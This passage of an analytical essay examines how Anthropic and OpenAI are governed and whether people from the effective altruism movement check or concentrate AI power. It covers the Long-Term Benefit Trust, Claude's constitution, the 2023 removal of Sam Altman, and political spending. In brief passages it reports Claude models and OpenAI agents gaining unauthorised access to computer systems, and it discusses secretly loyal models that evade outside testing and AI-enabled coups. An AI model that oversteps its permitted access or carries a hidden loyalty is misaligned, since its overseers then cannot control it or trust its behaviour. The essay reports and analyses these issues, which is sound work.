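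It isn't clear that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could bind Anthropic. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. A critic on the movement's own forum objected, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The listing changed who those shareholders are, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust is a real check on a chief executive only when his colleagues already distrust him, and a weak one when his staff believe in him.

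For about five months in 2026, while Anthropic prepared to go public, the Trust even lacked the board majority it existed to provide. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October. Four of the seven seats belonged to the Trust, but Kreps had resigned in May and nobody had replaced him. The remaining directors were three chosen by the Trust, the two Amodeis and one chosen by investors. If they had split three against three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. There is no sign that they did, and the trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat. Neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public at the time.

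Because the Trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust was meant to limit the founders, but its control of the board has allowed one of them a formal role in choosing directors.

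The structure does protect the company from buyers. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can weigh other interests, which is important if a would-be ruler tries to buy a lab. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the same protection leaves decisions about Claude with a small group. The Trust's power should grow once most of the founders have left, but that will be too late if the dangerous period comes within the next few years.

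### Claude's constitution

The passages on power in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, follow the same reasoning as Forethought's paper on coups. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that anyone seizing power illegitimately has always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution asks Claude to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.

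Claude is supposed to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by asking whether the person used methods widely accepted as fair, such as winning an election or building a better product, rather than fraud or force, whether courts, voters or a free press will still be able to hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic leaves most cases to the model's judgement, but forbids it to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever argument they give.

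People close to the movement had a large part in writing Claude's constitution. Its main author, Amanda Askell, belongs to Giving What We Can. Carlsmith wrote substantial portions, and Karnofsky commented on drafts and helped to get it released. But Carlsmith probably didn't originate the passages on power. In late 2025 users extracted an earlier version that already contained them from Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic must have trained before he arrived. It seems more likely that the idea was already common among people thinking about coups and reached a lab where several of them had friends. The passages are the best example of access producing something useful, and they carry out one of the coups paper's recommendations.

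Outsiders can read Anthropic's constitution for Claude, ask the public version of Claude for help with a coup, and publish the result. They can't test models that Anthropic keeps to itself, and the company says the constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models. A test of the public model would also miss a well-made hidden loyalty, since the model would refuse everyone except whoever it secretly served.

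The constitution binds Anthropic very little, since the company can rewrite it. Under it, Claude may object openly but should not sabotage its makers or resist retraining, because a model that fought correction would itself be dangerous. But this means that an executive who controlled the training could remove the refusal, and Claude wouldn't stop him. Preventing that would depend on the security measures in the coups paper, such as requiring several people to approve changes. The passages also barely cover gradual concentration. If Anthropic became too rich to govern by selling better products than its rivals, it could pass most of the questions Claude is supposed to ask.

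### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a great deal to defend a limit on government power. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said the company could not agree "in good conscience", as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* recounts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage other military contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon applied the label, and in August a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

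This is less reassuring about autonomous weapons than it first appears. Amodei mostly objected that present AI is too unreliable to choose targets without a human, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. But a robot army would be more useful to someone seizing power if it were reliable. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, also observed that Anthropic was exposed to the threat only because it had built systems for handling classified work, which its rivals had not.

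There is no good evidence that effective altruists caused the refusal. Amodei made the decision in public and denies belonging to the movement. Many people who share his worry about surveillance, including some members of Congress who objected to the Pentagon's threats, have no connection to effective altruism. Sam Altman claimed the same red lines for OpenAI while still hoping to negotiate a deal. Effective altruists can fairly say, though, that people in their movement helped build a company whose staff would support such a stand.

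The dispute played out in public statements and a court case, so outsiders can verify it more easily than anything Anthropic says about its internal safeguards. The refusal was also expensive, which makes it more credible. Outsiders still can't see how agencies used Claude under the contract before the dispute.

It is unclear how far Anthropic's two red lines limit anyone, since Anthropic chose them and could drop them. The Pentagon had meanwhile reached an agreement with xAI to use its Grok model in classified systems. Forethought recommends both contract terms that restrict governments and having several suppliers of military AI. Here the two recommendations conflicted, because a government with several suppliers can look for the one with the fewest conditions. Only a law that covered every supplier would prevent that.

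Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The accusation was crude, but people who fear power concentration should be uneasy when a private executive decides what an elected government's forces may do. A good reply is that Anthropic was refusing to supply something, as any seller may, and wasn't trying to command anyone. That reply would be weaker if the military came to depend on a single lab.

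### METR's examiners

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they report, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

The movement can claim more of the credit for this. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before he became one of the Trust's first trustees, and people from the same circles run both METR and much of Anthropic's safety work. But a serious accident may help evaluators get access to a lab at least as much as social ties do. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it then planned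 an independent review with METR. OpenAI, where the movement has far fewer friends, had also let METR researchers in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

This is the most useful of the three for outsiders, because METR can report things that nobody else could see. Readers will know when Anthropic has removed something only if METR is free to say so, and METR's refusal of gifts from AI companies gives them a reason to believe the rest of what it reports.

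METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can fine the bank or close it. METR can publish a finding, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Anthropic also invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave, whereas Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a system in which the plants could neither choose nor dismiss them. METR has mostly studied what AI systems might do by themselves, but a coup might come from a perfectly obedient system controlled by an executive. Examiners with an employee's access would be well placed to check who can train models in secret, if their brief includes it.

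### The promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the strongest evidence that access has drawbacks. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". It also repeats a critic's claim that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Under the revision, Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own if it thinks its models are unsafe, unless it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

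Jared Kaplan told Transformer that Anthropic had hoped its original promise would lead to a law or treaty, and that this hadn't happened. He thought that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would lose "any real credibility to talk about risks at all". Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies, defended the change. He wrote that very ambitious goals were slowing practical progress, much as a runner does worse by aiming for a world record than for a personal best. He also said that the old rules created pressure for the company's own risk assessments to underplay how capable its models were.

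The argument about pressure is an important admission that a company's staff have a reason not to find danger if finding it would force the company to stop. Karnofsky inferred that the requirement to stop should be dropped. Someone more worried about capture would have kept it and had outsiders do the assessment. Anthropic has since moved some way towards outside assessment by letting METR in, but by the time METR's staff arrived in October, a finding of danger would no longer have obliged Anthropic to pause unless it was well ahead of its competitors.

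Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, criticised an Anthropic policy defended by a co-founder of Transformer's main funder. He accepted much of the policy's logic, conceding that if OpenAI will release something dangerous anyway, Anthropic adds little harm by releasing its own version. But he objected that Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone when it meant that it will not. He concluded that voluntary promises don't work and that only binding rules will.

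Karnofsky's view of when to stop leaves a lot to judgement. Speaking for himself, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he would want no part of a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would make governments and other labs act or only earn ridicule. This reasoning is sensible for one careful person, but it means that nobody outside Anthropic could say in advance when the company would stop, or tell afterwards that it should have.

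Anthropic says it will still keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. This is the part of its promise that matters most for power concentration, because the leader of a lab that far ahead could use exclusive access to its AI to seize power. But Anthropic will judge for itself whether its lead is substantial. Its executives would have to announce that they were winning and then slow down when they had the least to fear from anyone else.

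### Whether safety-minded staff sped up the race

Many critics think people in the movement did harm simply by doing their jobs well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought it had become too commercial, and then built one of its strongest competitors. In 2017, Christiano and Dario Amodei had helped develop a way of training AI on human preferences. They intended it as safety research, but it later became one of the methods that made chatbots good enough to sell.

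On 18 November 2026, in a statement it organised, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's abandoned promise to pause. According to TNW, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People with such different views are unlikely to share a single motive, though some may have signed out of dislike for the company rather than concern about safety.

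Anthropic's own filing supports the central accusation. By Mowshowitz's account, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. It expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, and it won't slow down alone. In the coups paper, this process lets one lab pull so far ahead that its chief executive could act without anyone else's consent. Anthropic has many safety-minded staff, so its plan weakens the claim that their presence restrains the company.

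Carlsmith defends joining Anthropic by arguing that the AI industry would be worse without it. He may be right, since Google and OpenAI would presumably still be racing and perhaps neither would have published anything like Anthropic's constitution. He joined even though he accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent, which makes people think alike and discourages them from criticising the company.

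Neither side can test what would have happened without Anthropic, but its effect may differ between risks. Another strong competitor probably makes accidents more likely, because every lab has less time to be careful. It also makes it harder for any single company to dominate, and OpenAI would have been closer to dominance without Anthropic. So someone who worries mainly about concentrated power could reasonably be glad that Anthropic exists until it pulls clearly ahead. Anthropic would then become the company to worry about, and its safety-minded employees would have to resist the success they had worked for.

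### Who speaks when it costs them

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at Anthropic. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, about ten weeks before the company listed. He told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Neither greed nor a wish to help a rival lab can explain this.

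Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). If Anthropic punished every embarrassing remark, its senior staff would not write such things. This counts against the strongest version of the capture argument, in which a salary buys silence.

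Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter saying he had found it hard to let values govern actions, but he accused the company of nothing specific. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. His complaint may have been right, but making it didn't harm his career. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, a sacrifice that MacAskill praises, and the resulting publicity made the company drop its threat to take departing staff's vested shares. Few efforts to influence labs from the inside have had such a clear effect.

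Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings were about AI killing people, and they applied to the whole industry. Neither accused Anthropic's leaders of gathering too much power. The resignation closest to that subject came from outside the movement's circles. Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware engineer who had come from Meta, left OpenAI in March 2026 over its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. So there is decent evidence that safety-minded staff will make personal sacrifices to speak about extinction, but much less evidence about whether they would do the same over a founder's control of votes or a friendly lab's growing influence on government.

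Nobody can know how many employees had similar worries and kept quiet. Anthropic used to include secret non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and in 2024, after people on LessWrong raised the issue, it said it would not enforce them. Carlsmith still needs approval to write about his own work on Claude. If Anthropic let employees take concerns about its leaders' power to the trustees or METR's examiners without clearance and without losing shares, employees' silence would be stronger evidence that they had no such concerns.

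## The attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees who object to what a lab's leaders are doing usually lack that power and can only complain or resign. Two of the four directors had close ties to effective altruism. Five days later Altman had his job back, and both of them were leaving the board. The directors had used the kind of check on a lab's leader that people who fear concentrated power call for, but critics often cite the episode as proof that the effective altruism movement grabs power and uses it badly.

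### The grant that came with a board seat

In 2017 OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy to fund some safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $30 million over three years, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if advanced AI arrived soon, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research, none of which concerned the power of whoever ran the company.

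*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) noted that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that the sum still meant little to OpenAI, and that the real benefit to the lab was the approval of people known for worrying about AI. He seems to have been right about the money, since Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, more than 300 times as much. Any influence effective altruists still had over OpenAI by then came from their members on its board.

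Open Philanthropy's gains are harder to establish. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the movement's forum, one participant wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had departed to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year.

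### Who sat on the board, and what it could do

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they thought advanced AI might be the most dangerous invention in history. beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, which excerpts a New Yorker investigation, notes that the board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. When OpenAI later created a commercial arm to raise money, the nonprofit kept control of it. Investors, including Microsoft, got a claim on future profits but no seats on the board. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning.

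Three directors resigned during 2023, which left six.

| Director | Main job | Tie to effective altruism | Part in the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | None known | Lost his seat, then resigned from the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None known | Voted for it, then changed sides |
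| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Not an adherent, though he sat on the board of Moskovitz's company, Asana | Voted for it and stayed on the new board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the centre | Voted for it and left |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism | Voted for it and left |

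Removing Altman required four votes on the six-member board, so Toner and McCauley could not have done it without both Sutskever and D'Angelo, or the other way around.

### How the plan began

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year beforehand, but thought it impossible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The resignations of 2023 removed that obstacle. Toner also testified that the decision began partly with an approach from Sutskever, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

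After Sutskever spoke to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for evidence. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, by disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman heard about the discussions he would find a way to end them.

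Altman was meanwhile in a dispute with Toner. In October she had co-written a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) reported her later claim that Altman had responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who started the move against Altman, had recently been willing to side with him against Toner, one of the two directors with ties to effective altruism. He thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her, so the directors who moved against Altman don't look like a disciplined faction.

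### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes their decision as unanimous.

The directors told Altman of their decision the next day, minutes before the public announcement. The announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did several senior researchers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that the directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

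By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, which the dismissal put at risk. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but the two sides didn't settle the terms in time. That weekend the directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The directors then issued a statement saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, again without examples. Murati refused to put her name to it. She had told the board that she would serve as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" its decision, and by then she was working to bring Altman back. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former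 chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. When Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going, she replied that the situation was "very bad."

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

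The directors gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman agreed to stay off the board for the time being and to accept an outside review.

Money must have influenced some of the signers, since employees with shares in an $86 billion company had a lot to lose if it collapsed. But in the letter they also complained about how the directors had acted and about Murati's replacement within two days. Most of the signers had never seen the evidence. Murati was best placed to explain it because she had supplied most of it, but Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team so. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would help decide it.

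### What the reviews and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced its conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board the same month. The journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the outgoing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. OpenAI has never published a written report, so outsiders can't judge the reasoning. The conclusion also doesn't show that the board was wrong to remove Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't oblige it to.

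Musk's case went to trial in April 2026. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves, which made Altman's honesty a central issue. Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave evidence against him.

Toner testified that the board learnt about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Sutskever stood by the memo. When Musk's lawyer named all four, Altman said he did not agree that he had lied to or misled them, The Mendocino Voice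 reports.

These witnesses had interests too, as Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever still held OpenAI shares, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it ran against these financial ties to OpenAI.

Sutskever's testimony showed how poorly the directors had prepared. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had relied almost entirely on Murati and had not spoken to most of the people the memo named. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever acknowledged that he knew this only secondhand.

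On that point, the accusation was more credible than the evidence he had for it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's sworn testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe him. If the directors had obtained that statement in writing before they voted, they could have given the staff a specific reason for removing Altman. But Murati also said her concerns were "completely management related", so she did not see them as a warning about the future of humanity.

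On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts Musk's claim at $150 billion. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Because the verdict was based on timing, it doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

### The merger talks

Sutskever testified that Anthropic proposed, on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. On a call with the directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

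Toner disputes this account, though not that the call took place. Marketing AI Institute quotes her public reply that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever about the other directors' views. Sutskever's memory was hazy on several details, and he was being questioned by a lawyer for OpenAI, which stood to gain by making the directors look like agents of a rival. Toner has her own reputation to protect.

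If Sutskever is even roughly right, this is the most damaging part of the story for people who say they oppose concentrated power. OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the few companies able to build the strongest models, and a merger would have removed one of the rivals that keep any single lab in check. Anthropic was to take over the leadership, which would presumably have put OpenAI under Dario Amodei, the brother-in-law of the man who first held the movement's seat on its board. Sutskever wrote in his memo, again relying on Murati, that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired when he worked there.

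A director whose main worry was that one man had too much control over AGI would not have wanted to put another man in charge of two companies. Any director who supported the merger presumably cared more about who led the leading lab than about how much power that person would have. The merger can still be defended on other grounds. It would have left one fewer competitor in the race, and OpenAI's charter had promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. The directors may also just have been looking for a way to keep the company alive while its staff prepared to leave.

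### How far ideology explains the vote

The directors' critics think a small group with a shared creed tried to take over a leading lab. They can point to the grant that first bought the movement a seat, the self-deleting emails, the failure to give Altman a hearing and the call to Anthropic. They can also cite Toner's reply when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, she said that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that might be true, but he thought it "definitely" wasn't true then.

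Effective altruism explains the vote itself poorly. Sutskever began the plan and Murati supplied most of the evidence, and neither belonged to the movement. Murati had put her complaints about Altman's management in writing in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. D'Angelo's vote was as necessary as Toner's. An ordinary struggle over rank also contributed. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October, and one complaint in the memo was that Altman had given Sutskever and another researcher conflicting accounts of how the company would be run.

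The reasons the directors gave would worry any board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a nonprofit's board oversees its chief executive on behalf of the mission and may dismiss one who isn't advancing it. He said a board can't accept a chief executive who releases a model without the required safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000, and he was assuming that its version of the facts was true, but his description of a board's duty is conventional and doesn't depend on any view about AI.

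Ideology does seem to explain how long the directors held out. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" as long as his "hand" was not on AGI. That is her summary, not their words, but Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors believed his position entrusted him with humanity's future and that he "could not be trusted" with it. Someone who believes that will accept losses that an ordinary company director would consider absurd.

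OpenAI's founders had written something close to that belief into the company's purpose, so it was not peculiar to effective altruism. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, and that this was one reason they refused to let Musk take charge. Toner and McCauley applied the same principle to Altman. On the evidence so far, their ties to the movement explain how they joined the board and why they were slow to give in, but explain much less about why four directors agreed to remove Altman.

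The board's vote to remove Altman looks more like a legitimate check than a takeover. The directors' actions over the following weekend, especially the merger call, are harder to defend. The directors also had little to show the staff to justify the vote, which made it hard to tell from a plot.

### Why the check failed

Altman himself has described the problem fairly. In a podcast interview quoted at the trial, he said that no one person should have total control over AGI and that, although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

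The directors could fire Altman, but they didn't control the researchers and computing power that made his job powerful. The researchers could leave, and Microsoft, which supplied much of the computing power, was ready to hire them all. ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't returned. If she was right, the directors couldn't have kept him out without risking the company itself.

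The directors judging Altman also depended on him for most of what they knew about the company. To get information without going through him, they turned to two of his subordinates, both of whom later supported his return.

Secrecy helped the directors reach a vote, but keeping their reasons secret afterwards ruined the attempt. Sutskever may have been right that Altman would have stopped the plan if he had heard of it, but this reason for secrecy ended when they dismissed him. They could then have published a few dated examples of his conduct, or at least shown them to the senior staff. Doing so would probably have exposed Murati as their main source, and she had not agreed to be named. A better-prepared board would first have asked outside lawyers to interview the witnesses, found a successor who knew the reasons and was willing to defend them, and worked out what to say to Microsoft, which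 had little notice of the dismissal.

Even that might not have been enough, because the staff really did want Altman back. This is an uncomfortable case for anyone worried about AI-enabled coups. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and Forethought's researchers hope that people will use this to restrain a lab's chief executive. OpenAI's employees used it in 2023 to get theirs reinstated. Nobody had asked them to help with a coup, and many might refuse if asked. But out of loyalty to a popular leader, they defeated the board, the only body with the legal power to remove him.

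The next such contest may not depend on the staff. If AI systems do most of a lab's research, a chief executive could ignore a mass resignation, and so could a board that controlled the systems. The outcome would then depend on who controlled the company's computers on the day of the dismissal. If the board relied on the chief executive's staff to cut off his access, its vote could have no effect. It would need arrangements made in advance, such as a rule that no one person can approve changes to the strongest models, and a contract requiring the cloud provider to follow the board in a dispute. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have the same problem in a dispute with the company's founders, whom many of the staff admire.

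### What it did to the movement's standing

The movement lost its most direct access to OpenAI when Toner and McCauley left the board, because nobody with close ties to it took their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Her team had studied several dangers, including a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024 and also broke up the team working on keeping very advanced AI under human control. Nobody can show that the board's defeat caused these closures, since commercial pressure also favored them, but the safety staff no longer had the same allies among the directors.

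Investors learnt that a few outsiders with no shares could put an $86 billion company at risk over a weekend. They still bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026, although its trustees can elect most of the board. They may have concluded from OpenAI that such overseers rarely win these disputes, or they may have trusted Anthropic's founders, who distance themselves from effective altruism.

The effect on officials is harder to measure, partly because the backlash against the movement in Washington had other causes. Toner remained in policy work and now leads the Georgetown centre as its interim director, which suggests that the episode didn't ruin her reputation there. But it did make the movement's personal ties useful to its opponents. In the 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer led Sutskever from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario.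 By linking these names, she could suggest a plot without having to prove one.

The episode is useful but limited evidence of the movement's willingness to confront a lab. Toner and McCauley acted against a powerful chief executive and lost the access that Open Philanthropy had once thought worth $30 million. However, they had nothing to gain financially from OpenAI's success, and its main rival, Anthropic, was the lab where the movement had the most friends. Challenging Altman took some independence, but much less than it would take to dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

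## Political spending and the charge that the movement seeks power

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of people who worked on AI policy in Congress. Since then, effective altruists and their allies have campaigned for state laws and spent large sums on elections. Opponents accuse the movement of quietly gaining power while warning about its concentration, but nobody has shown that effective altruists or their allies broke any law.

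### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Fortune's 2023 summary of Politico's findings. Critics feared that the fellows' network would distract Congress with AI's long-term risks. Many of the links ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created". The funding was real, though Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* adds that allies of faster AI development, who had an interest in the story, had been encouraging the press to look into such influence.

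Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This suggests they weren't using Congress as a route to jobs at AI labs. It also means a private funder's choice of people can shape government long after the grant ends.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He describes the AI industry as inserting its staff into Congress in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is inaccurate, because the money came from a foundation, not a lab. But Moskovitz and Tuna, the fellows' ultimate funders, had not yet moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2023,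 so they had a personal stake in a company that Congress might regulate. There is no evidence that any fellow altered a bill to help Anthropic.

Influence through the RAND Corporation is better documented. Its head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action that the White House was about to take. RAND had received Open Philanthropy money, and Matheny was also one of Anthropic's trustees that year. He was right to step down as a trustee in December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, but RAND had already given its advice by then.

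### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

The movement's allies fought their first big legislative battle publicly, over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to guard against catastrophic harm, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

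Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it. New York adopted the similar RAISE Act, whose primary author was state assembly member Alex Bores. Both laws have become models for other states.

These laws are a modest gain for anyone worried about a coup. Published rules and incident reports give outsiders something to check, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. But neither law would stop a chief executive from training a secretly loyal model, and most of SB 1047's stronger requirements did not survive. The campaign also created lasting anger in the technology industry, so the movement suffered much of the political damage that a strong law would have caused, even though the law it got was weaker.

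### The money in the 2026 elections

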